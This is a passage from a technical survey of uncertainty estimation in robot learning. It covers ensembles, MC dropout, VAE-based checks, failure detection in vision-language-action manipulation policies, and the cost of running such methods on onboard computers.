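All four tests imitate faulty sensors, but the paper's motivating example is a pedestrian who behaves in a new way, such as someone on a personal vehicle who does not make room. When Lütjens and colleagues tested uncooperative pedestrians, the uncertainty did not rise significantly, so the method detected faulty observations much better than unfamiliar behaviour. They suggest that such pedestrians may not look new to the networks, because cooperative ones also walk in straight lines when they are far away. They also mention that dropout tends to be overconfident.

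### Switching to the most certain controller

A robot with several sensors can respond to a fault by switching to another sensor. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, implemented this on a real one-fifth-scale car on an oval dirt track. Three networks could each steer the car alone, one using GPS-based measurements of its position and motion, one using the left camera and one using the right. All three had learned from 100 laps driven by a conventional optimal controller.

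At each moment, every network makes ten passes with dropout. The car adds the epistemic and aleatoric variance of each network's steering command and follows the command with the lowest total. Lee and colleagues preferred this to a weighted average because averaging two sensible commands can produce a dangerous one. If one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average leads straight into it.

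They then disturbed the sensors by making the GPS position jump off the track or drawing grey bars across the camera images. Each network crashed quickly in all ten of its trials when driving alone. The combined system completed three runs of 17 laps without a failure. The table shows how often each network was in control.

| Sensor disturbed | GPS network | Left camera network | Right camera network |
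|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

This is one of the clearest successes on a real vehicle, but a narrow one, because the noise was severe and at least one sensor always worked. A disturbed GPS signal raised the variance of its network by orders of magnitude, while grey bars only doubled the variance of the left camera's network. A subtler fault might not change the networks' ranking. Lee and colleagues did not compare the system with a simple check for impossible GPS positions, which could have caught a car that appeared to be off the track. Because the networks use different sensors, the system compares their individual uncertainties without measuring how far they disagree.

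### Translating unfamiliar images before judging them

The grey bars made the network less certain, but McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* that other unfamiliar images may not. Even an ensemble that represented the posterior exactly could be confidently wrong about a type of image missing from its training data.

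To catch such errors without raising an alarm at every unfamiliar image, McAllister and colleagues translate each image into ones that the collision predictor has learned to handle. They use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs an image from that list. The procedure is:

1. Train the VAE and the collision predictor on the familiar environment.
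2. Compress a new image *x*\* into a probability distribution over lists *z*.
3. Draw several lists and reconstruct an image *x* from each. These images tend to look like training images, because the VAE has learned to produce nothing else.
4. Feed each reconstruction to collision predictors with different weights *w*, and measure the spread of their predictions.

In symbols, the prediction for a sequence of actions *A* averages over all three sources of variation:

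$$p(y\mid x^*,A)=\iiint p(y\mid x,A,w)\;p(w\mid D)\;p(x\mid z)\;p(z\mid x^*)\;dw\,dx\,dz$$

If only the wall colour is new, the reconstructions may differ in colour but show the same walls, so the collision predictions agree. An unfamiliar traffic cone in the robot's path may appear as an obstacle in some reconstructions and not in others, so the predictions differ.

The robot calls for help when μ − βσ is below 2 seconds, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted time to collision over 100 samples. A larger β makes it call more often. The scoring assumes that a call always prevents the crash.

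The experiments used simulation and recordings from a real model car. The car's training data consisted of 53,018 short motions recorded in one building, and its test data consisted of 29,138 recorded in another. The networks did not steer the car during the test. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted when the car drives itself for a given share of the time.

| Method | 50% of the time | 80% | 90% |
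|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 85.3 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| MC dropout with learned rates | 82.0 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| MC dropout with learned rates, plus VAE | 88.9 | 70.9 | 56.6 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 89.6 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble plus VAE | 91.4 | 76.6 | 64.0 |
| Alarm for unlikely images only | 23.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

The ensemble made the largest difference. With the car driving itself 80% of the time, the ensemble averted 10 percentage points more crashes than one ordinary network, and adding the VAE averted only 1.3 points more. At 90%, adding the VAE made the ensemble slightly worse. A plain ensemble therefore worked fairly well despite this change of building, though the failure that McAllister and colleagues describe may be real in principle.

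The bottom row shows that a detector that responds only to novelty can do worse than random calls for help. This detector averted less than a quarter of the crashes, while calling for help at random half the time should avert roughly half. Its scores for images from the two buildings also overlapped considerably.

McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the VAE's image-compressing network may itself fail on unfamiliar input. If it drops a new obstacle entirely, every reconstruction will show a clear floor and the predictors will all predict that it is safe to continue.

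### From perception to control

In the experiments so far, one network maps sensor data almost directly to a steering command or a collision probability. Many robots instead use one component to interpret the image and another to decide how to move, so uncertainty in the first must be passed to the second.

Toubeh and Tokekar (2019), in *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation from Deep Learning-Based Perception*, did this with a cost map. A network labels every pixel of an aerial photograph as road, car, person and so on, and each label has a fixed cost. A conventional route planner for a ground robot then minimises the sum of

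$$C(\text{pixel})=\text{cost of its label}+\lambda\times\text{standard deviation of that cost}$$

The standard deviation comes either from several passes with dropout or from several bootstrapped networks. The planner computed routes offline on 20 photographs, with ten start and goal positions each. Its expected cost for each route was compared with the actual cost, based on hand-drawn labels. The surprise is the gap between the two as a fraction of the actual cost.

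| Source of the map | Actual cost of the route | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn labels | 3,200 | 0 |
| One network, no uncertainty | 7,925 | 0.591 |
| With dropout | 6,911 | 0.484 |
| With bootstrapped networks | 7,303 | 0.427 |

The paper concludes that the routes could be 18% less risky on average. That figure matches the fall in surprise with dropout, but the actual cost fell by only 13% with dropout and 8% with bootstrapping. All these routes still had more than twice the cost of those planned from correct labels. On photographs of a farm outside the training set, dropout gave less surprise than bootstrapping, so the better method depended on the images. Adding more passes or networks changed little in either case.

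When two successive components both have uncertain weights, the number of samples multiplies. Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza (2022), in *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation*, simulated a drone that had to fly through gates on a circular track. A perception network compresses each camera image into ten numbers, and running it 32 times with dropout gives 32 versions of them. Five control networks then process each version, and each network predicts a mean and a variance for four velocities. One image therefore produces 32 × 5 = 160 control predictions. Adding a third component with five networks would bring the total to 800.

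Arnez and colleagues displaced the gates at random and counted how many the drone passed, out of a maximum of 32.

| Perception samples × control networks | How the drone chose its command | Small displacements | Large displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Mean prediction | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 × 5 | Mean of all | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| 32 × 5, no dropout in perception | Mean of all | 17.7 | 6.0 |
| 32 × 5, dropout in perception | Mean of all | 19.8 | 9.2 |
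| 32 × 5, dropout in perception | One selected control network | 28.9 | 23.1 |

Increasing the number of predictions from 5 to 160 without dropout gained less than half a gate on the easier tracks. Changing how the drone used the same 160 predictions gained nine gates. When two gates were in view, some predictions turned left and others right, so their mean pointed between the gates. Lee and colleagues chose one controller because of the same problem.

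The selection rule picks the control network whose predictions vary least across the 32 perception samples. It also uses the lowest velocities that network predicts, while the comparison drones fly at the mean. Part of the improvement may come from flying more slowly, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of choosing the network. A constant-caution baseline like the one in Kahn and colleagues' simulation would have helped.

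### Using the spread as a safety margin

A planner can also turn the predicted standard deviation into a minimum distance or another hard limit.

The simulated wheeled robot that circled a couch in Ataei and Dhiman's experiments works this way. Its controller uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. A command is acceptable only if this number will not fall too fast. Writing *C* for the amount by which a command satisfies that condition, the controller requires

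$$\mathbb{E}[C]-k\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C]}\;\ge\;\zeta$$

where ζ is a fixed margin and *k* grows with the required probability of staying safe. It is 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%.

Their combined method, DADEE, adds the variance of an anchored ensemble to the ensemble's squared error, as predicted by a separate network. The table gives the percentage of relevant steps on which the robot broke a safety constraint, which was 24.2% with no uncertainty estimate.

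| Source of the variance | 50% required | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 8.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Anchored ensemble only | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Learned error size only | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Both (DADEE) | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

At 50%, *k* is zero, so the variance has no effect on the constraint. Yet the anchored ensemble had less than a quarter as many violations as the robot that ignored uncertainty. That reduction probably comes from averaging the networks' predictions. The further drop from 5.8% to 0.4% is better evidence that the variance was useful. MC dropout hardly improved beyond 60%. DADEE did best at three of the five settings, but its advantage over the anchored ensemble was small. Ataei and Dhiman left tests on real robots for future work.

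Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, trained three networks to predict where a pedestrian will walk over the next 4.8 seconds. Their planner for crowded places combines the predictions, uses their total variance to draw an ellipse around each future position, and keeps the robot outside it.

In simulations with 20 recorded pedestrians, the robot collided with someone when its planner used only a single predicted path. When the planner used the ellipses, the robot stayed at least 0.92 metres away from people and took 20 seconds instead of 17.2. The results also depended on how the planner used the ellipses. With a control barrier function, the robot reached the goal in all five runs, on a path of about 17 metres. With a fixed exclusion zone, it also reached the goal every time, but on a path of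 38 metres. With a limit on the probability of collision, it stayed farthest from people, at 2.25 metres, but reached the goal in only three of the five runs.

They also recorded people in a corridor three metres wide and planned a robot's path among the recorded tracks, so the pedestrians could not react to the robot. With two pedestrians, the probability limit left a gap of 0.18 metres, just under the 0.2 metres counted as safe in the simulations. Because the ellipses use total variance, the results do not show whether disagreement between the three networks contributed anything beyond the predicted noise.

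### Recent work on crowds

Researchers studying robot navigation in crowds have not settled on ensembles. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) compares them with MC dropout in a simulated robot. The robot normally adapts to the people around it but switches to cautious collision avoidance when its policy is uncertain, which reduced collisions in disturbed environments. Dropout reacted more strongly to the disturbances than the ensemble did and better matched the type of uncertainty to its cause.

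Gustafsson and colleagues found the opposite for driving images. One possible reason is that Flögel and colleagues used a higher dropout rate for testing than for training, which directly increases the spread. An ensemble has no such setting to adjust after training.

*Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (Sun, Diao and colleagues, 2025) also uses an ensemble on a real robot moving among people, to rate the risk of nearby points it could head for. The robot discards points on which the members disagree too much, filters the rest by predicted noise, and drives towards the remaining point with the lowest risk. In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed the comparison methods in success rate and in respecting people's personal space. However, the risk ratings in the training data came from a handwritten formula based on distances and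 directions, so agreement between members means only that they have learned the formula, which may itself misjudge a situation.

Other systems use adaptive conformal prediction to measure prediction errors while the robot is moving. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), a robot receives these error estimates along with its other observations and learns to avoid places where people may walk. It succeeded in 96.9% of familiar simulated scenarios and was more robust than earlier methods when pedestrians changed speed, followed different rules or walked in groups. The paper also reports tests on a real robot in sparse and dense crowds. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces circular regions with ellipses and reaches 97.8% in a familiar setting. The paper describes the task in that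 setting as close to saturation.

These systems do not rely on disagreement among several networks. But, like Cao and Bansal's filter for the slippery patch, they can widen their margins only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of the robot.

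## Failure detection in large manipulation policies

The navigation networks in the previous section were fairly small, and most predicted only a few numbers, such as a collision probability or a steering angle. The largest policies for robot arms have hundreds of millions or billions of weights and generate a whole sequence of movements from random noise. A second copy of such a network takes a lot of memory and computation, and even identical copies can produce different movements because of the noise. Three methods from 2026 measure disagreement in these policies. Where researchers compared a second trained policy with substitutes that need less computation, disagreement with the second policy has so far detected failures most accurately, though sometimes by only a couple of points.

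### How a policy turns noise into movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movements. A vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, processes these inputs once per decision. A second network, the action expert, then generates a chunk of perhaps 10 to 50 consecutive actions. The robot often carries out only half of them before the policy processes new images and generates another chunk.

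Most recent policies train the action expert by flow matching. Let *x*₁ be a chunk of actions from a human demonstration and *x*₀ a chunk of pure noise. Training mixes the two in a proportion set by the flow time *s*, which runs from 0 to 1 and has nothing to do with time on the robot's clock:

$$x_s=(1-s)\,x_0+s\,x_1$$

This mixture moves from the noise to the demonstration with velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀. The network receives *x*ₛ, *s* and the observation, and learns to predict that velocity by minimising the squared error. Many pairs of noise and demonstration could have produced the same mixture, so the network learns the average velocity over those pairs.

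To choose actions, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity *v* in *T* small steps:

$$x_{s+1/T}=x_s+\frac1T\,v(x_s,s)$$

With ten steps, a common setting, each decision needs ten passes of the action expert but only one of the vision-language model.

### Several right answers

Running one policy many times with different noise gives a spread of actions. An engineer could use this spread as an uncertainty estimate, but it would mostly capture aleatoric uncertainty, because it mostly reflects variety in the demonstrations. If people picked up a mug by the handle half the time and by the rim the other half, the sampled actions should split the same way, and more demonstrations would not change that.

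A policy can also generate nearly the same wrong movement from every noise sample. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) shows a simulated robot that grasps a bowl correctly but puts it down where the plate was in the training data. A policy that has memorised a position like this may show little spread across samples.

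Römer and colleagues compared several scores with the success rates of three policies on ten long household tasks in simulation. They calculated each score from the first images of a task. In the table, 1 means a higher score always went with a lower success rate, and 0 means no relation.

| Score | SmolVLA (550 million weights) | X-VLA (900 million) | FastWAM (6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one policy's sampled actions | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |
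| Distance between two policies' sampled actions | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Velocity-field disagreement between two policies | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

FastWAM's actions were more varied on the tasks it was better at, which is the opposite of what a monitor needs.

The middle row shows that a second policy is not enough by itself. Here each policy started from its own noise, so even if their weights were the same, one might reach for the handle and the other for the rim by chance.

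### Velocity-field disagreement

The method in the bottom row avoids this problem by comparing the velocities that two policies predict for the same half-finished chunk. Römer and colleagues derive it from the mutual information between the output and the weights, the epistemic measure from the first section. Nobody can calculate that directly for a chunk with hundreds of numbers, so they replace it in stages:

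1. The mutual information is the average KL divergence between each member's distribution of actions and the distribution of the whole ensemble.
2. This is never larger than the average KL divergence between pairs of members, which is easier to work with.
3. For two flow-matching models, the KL divergence depends only on the difference between their velocities *u*¹ and *u*²:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_s\sim p^1_s}\Big[\big\|u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\big\|^2\Big]\,ds$$

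At *s* = 0 both models start from the same noise distribution, so the divergence is zero. It grows as the velocities push the two distributions apart, at a rate equal to the average product of the difference between the velocities and the difference between the slopes of the log densities. In flow matching, the difference between the slopes is *s*/(1 − *s*) times the difference between the velocities, so the rate is the average squared difference between the velocities, weighted by *s*/(1 − *s*).

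As a check, suppose an action is a single number, and two policies produce Gaussian distributions with means 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The exact divergence is 0.5 nats, and adding up the weighted differences at ten flow times gives 0.498.

The weight is 0.11 at *s* = 0.1 and 9 at *s* = 0.9, so a difference counts most when the chunk is nearly finished. Late flow times were also the most informative in the experiments. With four members, using only *s* = 0.8 was as accurate as using several flow times.

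Switching to pairs of members also removes the upper limit on an ensemble's mutual information, because the divergence between two members can grow without bound. The score is still zero if both members make the same mistake.

Training several large policies from scratch would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained policy several times, with the data in a different random order each time. The resulting ensemble members are closely related, and any gap left by the pretraining is probably common to all of them. Even so, an ensemble of two ranked the household tasks by difficulty about as well as larger ensembles did.

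If the score measures missing knowledge, new demonstrations should help most where it is high. Römer and colleagues tested this by using the score to decide which demonstrations to collect for three tasks on a real arm. After 150 demonstrations, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the best of the other selection methods. This is good evidence that the score measures epistemic uncertainty at least partly.

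### Accuracy and computing time

The score then served as an alarm, with conformal thresholds set from successful runs. Push-T is a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place under familiar conditions. LIBERO-Plus is a set of simulated household tasks with changes such as a moved camera or different lighting. The real arm worked with unfamiliar objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan.

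| Test | Failed runs caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 38% | 11% | 64% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 92% | 34% | 79% |
| Real arm | 60% | 13% | 73% |

The average balanced accuracy is 72%, 8 percentage points above the best competing method, Xu and colleagues' detector for unfamiliar observations. On the real arm, their detector raised false alarms on about half of the successful runs, because the policy often succeeded even with a piece of fruit on the table.

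The same detector, however, caught 90% of the real arm's failures and raised its alarms earlier, on average 14% of the way through the longest run, against 51% for velocity-field disagreement. Its timestep-wise accuracy was therefore higher, at 0.64 against 0.58. In one of the three tasks, putting a Lego brick in a drawer, velocity-field disagreement caught only 30% of the failures. A team more worried about missed failures than needless stops might reasonably prefer the same detector despite its lower balanced accuracy.

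For the real-arm runs, Römer and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with the amount of computation. SmolVLA alone took 170 milliseconds per decision on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card.

| Compared with the acting policy | Flow times | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other members | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms | 2.48× |
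| One other member | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| One other member | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| One other member | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms | 1.19× |
| A perturbed copy of the policy | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms | 1.17× |

Adding a second ensemble member less than doubles the time because it doesn't generate its own actions. It uses the half-finished chunks that the acting policy already produces. It needs one pass of its vision-language model, which takes about 25 milliseconds, and one velocity prediction at each chosen flow time, each taking about 14 milliseconds for eight chunks.

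This robot carries out each chunk of 15 actions at 15 actions per second, so it makes one decision per second. Every configuration in the table runs within that second, including the four-member ensemble, which takes about 420 milliseconds.

### Perturbing one policy instead of training two

The perturbed copy in the bottom row needs no extra training. Römer and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the policy's weights, scaled to the spread of values in each weight matrix, and use the same noise for every run. If small changes to the weights greatly change the predicted movement, the training data probably did not determine that movement well. This is a crude approximation of a posterior, because the amount of noise does not depend on how tightly the data constrain each weight.

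The copy was two points less accurate than a trained second member with the same settings, a gap no larger than the variation between sets of calibration runs. Perturbing only the action expert was faster, taking 1.08 times as long as the policy alone, but balanced accuracy was at most 62%. Much of the useful disagreement seems to come from how the vision-language model processes the scene.

Lee and Har build their whole method on perturbed weights, and they also perturb the vision-language model. For a weight matrix with *d* inputs, the change is

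$$\Delta W=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A B^{\top}$$

where *A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each, and σ sets the strength. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, this takes about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million. The procedure is:

1. Create four perturbed versions of the policy at the start of a run and keep them fixed until it ends.
2. At each decision, generate a chunk with the original policy and with each perturbed version, all from the same starting noise.
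3. Calculate the variance of each action across the five versions, and average it over the chunk.
4. Average this score over the last five decisions and compare it with a conformal threshold.

The robot always follows the original policy. Because the starting noise is the same, any difference between the chunks comes from the weights.

Lee and Har tested the method with π0.5, a large policy from the company Physical Intelligence, in 6,000 simulated runs. The runs fell into 12 groups, in which objects had moved or looked different, or the surroundings had changed.

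| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across perturbed weights | 0.866 | 76.0% |
| Variance across noise samples | 0.814 | 71.2% |
| Entropy across noise samples | 0.843 | 70.6% |
| Best detector for unfamiliar inputs | 0.736 | 63.0% |

The top two rows use the same formula and number of chunks, so comparing them isolates the effect of varying the weights instead of the noise. Varying the weights gave a higher AUROC in all 12 groups. The entropy of the noise samples is more competitive than its average suggests, with a higher AUROC than varying the weights in six groups, including all three with long tasks. The spread of sampled actions can evidently help to predict failure even though it isn't epistemic, perhaps because a policy that alternates between two plans is more likely to fail at both.

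The main practical difficulty is choosing σ. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation, 0.1 for π0.5 fine-tuned on a real arm, and 0.05 for another policy, OpenVLA-OFT. On the real arm, raising σ to 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Lee and Har used 20 successful and 10 failed runs to find the right value for the arm. The method needs no training, but it does need some examples of failure to set σ, which the conformal threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

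The arm had learned to put a green cup in a box, and the test used a black cup instead. Over 50 runs, the perturbation method reached an AUROC of 0.862, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs reached 0.948. With only one task and one changed object, unfamiliarity and failure may coincide more often.

Lee and Har did not measure computing time. Most of the benefit came from the first perturbed version, since increasing the total from two versions to five raised the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.866.

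### Why reported variance can vanish

The last-layer Laplace approximation also works from a single trained policy, and it does account for how tightly the data constrain the weights. In an ordinary network, one formula converts the last layer's uncertainty into the variance of the output. In flow matching, the last layer acts at every step, so its uncertainty has to be carried through all of them. BayesDiff, a 2024 method for image generators, does this by updating a mean and a variance from one step to the next.

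In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that the variance BayesDiff reports shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller. The simplest case shows why. Suppose the uncertain weights add an unknown constant error *e*, with variance σ², to the velocity. The policy takes *T* steps of length 1/*T*, and its weights stay the same throughout, so it makes the same error at each one. BayesDiff treats the weights as independent of the chunk they have produced so far, which amounts to drawing a fresh error *e*ᵢ at every step:

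$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{e}{T}\Big)=\sigma^2}_{\text{same weights throughout}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{e_i}{T}\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}}_{\text{fresh weights at each step}}$$

A velocity error that stays the same at every step accumulates, while independent errors would mostly cancel. If the monitor treats a constant error as independent at each step, it reports a tenth of the true variance with ten steps and a fiftieth with 50. Taking more, smaller steps improves the policy's actions by following the velocities more accurately, but it also makes the monitor less sensitive.

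In a real policy, later steps can amplify or shrink earlier errors, so the loss is not exactly a factor of *T*. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues measured the loss on three simulated manipulation tasks with 50 steps, against a reference of 6,000 draws from the same posterior. BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of the reference variance.

BayesDiff also ranked observations by uncertainty differently from the reference, so a lower threshold would not fix the problem. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues took the observations that the reference ranked as most and least uncertain and found that BayesDiff put at most 40% of them in the right group. Its ranking also changed with the number of steps.

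### Keeping the link between weights and actions

Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP) repairs the calculation by carrying one more quantity, the covariance *C* between the unfinished chunk and the weights. If the chunk and the weights were single numbers, with variances *P* and Σ, the updates would be

$$C_{i+1}=A\,C_i+B\,\Sigma,\qquad P_{i+1}=A^2P_i+2AB\,C_i+B^2\,\Sigma$$

*A* is the effect of a small change in the current chunk on the next one, and *B* is the effect of a small change in the weights. Both *C* and *P* start at zero.

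In the constant-error example, *A* = 1, *B* = 1/*T* and Σ = σ². With *T* = 2, the first step gives *C* = σ²/2 and *P* = σ²/4. The second step gives *P* = σ²/4 + σ²/2 + σ²/4 = σ², which is correct. The middle term comes from *C*, and without it the result would be σ²/2, as in BayesDiff.

For real chunks these quantities are matrices, and there are two ways to estimate *A*. CoMP-EKF uses derivatives and assumes the velocity changes almost linearly near the current chunk. CoMP-UKF runs a set of slightly different chunks through each step and measures where they end up, so it also captures some curvature. It needs 2*D* + 1 chunks, where *D* is the number of values in a chunk. With seven values per action, a sequence of 10 actions needs 141 chunks and a sequence of 50 needs 701. Both versions matched the reference variance to within 0.2% and put 77% to 93% of the extreme observations in the right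 group.

CoMP does not by itself prevent feature collapse. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave π0.5 ten tabletop tasks with increasingly vague instructions, such as "Put away cans" instead of a request to put the small canned tuna in the grey bin. The plain last-layer estimates hardly changed across these instructions. When the team added the observation embeddings described earlier, uncertainty rose with vagueness for every estimator except one that had already reached its upper limit.

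The failure detection tests used three tasks from the robomimic simulator with disturbed starting positions and nine unfamiliar tasks from LIBERO-90, chosen because π0.5 succeeded in 30% to 70% of attempts. The table gives balanced accuracy. Both versions of CoMP use the added embeddings, and the other methods based on a Laplace posterior use the plain last layer.

| Method | robomimic | LIBERO-90 |
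|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Entropy of final actions across posterior draws | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| Velocity-field disagreement across posterior draws | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| CoMP-EKF | 76.0% | 67.9% |
| CoMP-UKF | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| Velocity-field disagreement, two trained policies | 83.1% | – |

CoMP-UKF was clearly better than BayesDiff, so the repair matters in practice. It did no better than the other single-policy methods on robomimic and slightly better on LIBERO-90. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain on LIBERO-90, because 141 posterior draws with the same embeddings and number of network evaluations reached only 76.3%. On robomimic, a second trained policy beat every single-policy method by about six points. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues did not train a second policy for LIBERO-90, so CoMP's best result was never compared with its strongest competitor.

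A Laplace posterior takes much less storage than another policy. For π0.5, the posterior and added embeddings take up 206 megabytes, compared with 7.2 gigabytes for the policy's weights. It is less certain that a posterior takes less time to train. For SmolVLA, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues needed 1.8 GPU-hours to fit the posterior and 6.5 to train another policy. Römer and colleagues needed about five hours to fit a simpler last-layer posterior, but 30 minutes per round to fine-tune an existing second member. In their tests, the second member's disagreement also tracked success rates much better than that of a draw from the posterior.

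### Half a second or 89 milliseconds

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed their methods on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The table gives seconds per decision. DEUA, one of the baselines, adds a little noise back to a finished chunk and compares the velocities at that noised chunk across posterior draws.

| Method | π0.5, 10 actions per chunk | SmolVLA, 50 actions per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| DEUA | 0.50 | 0.54 |
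| BayesDiff | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| CoMP-UKF | 1.85 | 3.38 |
| CoMP-EKF | 2.13 | 10.98 |

Every method that works from a single trained policy took at least half a second. Römer and colleagues found that velocity-field disagreement added 89 milliseconds to SmolVLA, less than a tenth of the 1.11 seconds given above for a method and policy with the same names.

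Part of the gap arises because the teams timed different things. The 89 milliseconds exclude the 170 milliseconds SmolVLA takes to generate its actions, so the whole decision took 259 milliseconds. The A100 figures appear to cover the whole decision.

The two studies also used different settings. Römer and colleagues compared the policy with one other ensemble member at four flow times, using chunks of 30 actions. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues used 16 posterior draws at 11 flow times, with chunks of 50 actions. The 16 draws differ only in their last layer and could share most of the computation, so they need not take 16 times as much as one draw. The size of π0.5 also matters, since its weights take up six times as much memory as SmolVLA's.

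Hardware and software probably explain much of the remaining difference. DEUA adds little computation to the policy's own run, yet it took 0.54 seconds with SmolVLA. This suggests that the policy itself took far longer on the A100 than the 170 milliseconds measured on the newer RTX 5090. Neither team tested these factors separately, so comparisons within each table are more reliable than comparisons between the tables.

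In the A100 table, CoMP-UKF uses about as much compute as velocity-field disagreement for π0.5 but three times as much for SmolVLA, whose chunks are five times as long. It also raises peak memory to 10.8 gigabytes for π0.5, compared with 7.7 for DEUA.

A robot that needs a new chunk every second could wait 259 milliseconds for a checked one, but not 1.85 seconds. It could start moving before the check is finished, but the alarm might then come too late to prevent the movement. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues recommend CoMP for offline work, such as choosing demonstrations, and for settings where missing a failure is worse than deciding slowly. They describe real-time uncertainty estimation for robot policies as an open problem. Both teams measured their timings on GPUs far more powerful than the computers most mobile robots carry.

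## Time, memory and energy on an onboard computer

Most mobile robots carry battery-powered computers that are much slower than the GPUs in the previous section. On the Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer, an ensemble of ten depth networks takes more than a quarter of a second per image, which is too slow for live video. Some small collision-prediction networks can make a hundred predictions in 32 milliseconds without a GPU. A robot can use an ensemble if its network is small or if it needs only a few scores per second, although roboticists often call ensembles too computationally demanding for real-time use.

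### A simple cost model

Let *t* be the time for one forward pass, *s* the memory that one copy of the weights takes up, and *P* the power the processor draws while it works. A score that needs *M* passes and *K* stored copies then costs roughly

$$\text{time}=M\,t,\qquad \text{memory}=K\,s,\qquad \text{energy}=P\times\text{time}$$

For an ensemble of ten, *M* and *K* are both 10. For ten passes of MC dropout, *M* is also 10 but *K* is 1, so dropout saves memory but not time or energy. Gaussian variational inference stores two numbers per weight, so *K* is 2. Lee and colleagues chose dropout for their one-fifth-scale car partly because doubling the parameters would have made it hard to run large image networks on the car's computer.

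The time per pass is hard to predict from the network's size. *DeFM* (2026), which presents a family of networks for processing depth images, includes timings on the AGX Orin. Two designs, EfficientNet and RegNetY, were unexpectedly slow there because standard PyTorch does not always run their operations efficiently.

Optimizing the software can save as much time as using a smaller ensemble. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) timed a fruit detector on the Jetson Orin Nano Super, a smaller board in the same family. One pass took 29 milliseconds in PyTorch and 12 milliseconds with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for compiling a network for a particular GPU. Using TensorRT with 16-bit numbers cut the time to 6.2 milliseconds, and the energy above idle fell from about 0.255 to 0.084 joules per image. Four passes of this fastest version take 25 milliseconds, less than one pass in PyTorch.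 A team that has not compiled its network may therefore be able to add several ensemble members without slowing the robot.

A change can reduce energy use without reducing running time. Switching to 16-bit numbers in PyTorch alone cut the board's power from about 13 to 10.6 watts but made the detector no faster.

### Ten depth networks on a Jetson

Sudhakar and colleagues measured an ensemble on the AGX Orin in its 30-watt mode. Their main network, ResNet50-Monodepth2, predicts depth from images of 224 by 224 pixels. They also tested FastDepth, a much smaller network designed for embedded computers.

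| | ResNet50-Monodepth2 | FastDepth |
|---|---|---|
| One network: time per image | 27 ms | 12 ms |
| One network: memory | 138 MB | 16 MB |
| Ensemble of ten: added time | 252 ms | 112 ms |
| Ensemble of ten: added energy | 1,857 mJ | 608 mJ |
| Ensemble of ten: added memory | 1,245 MB | 143 MB |
| GPU power during the added passes | 7.4 W | 5.4 W |

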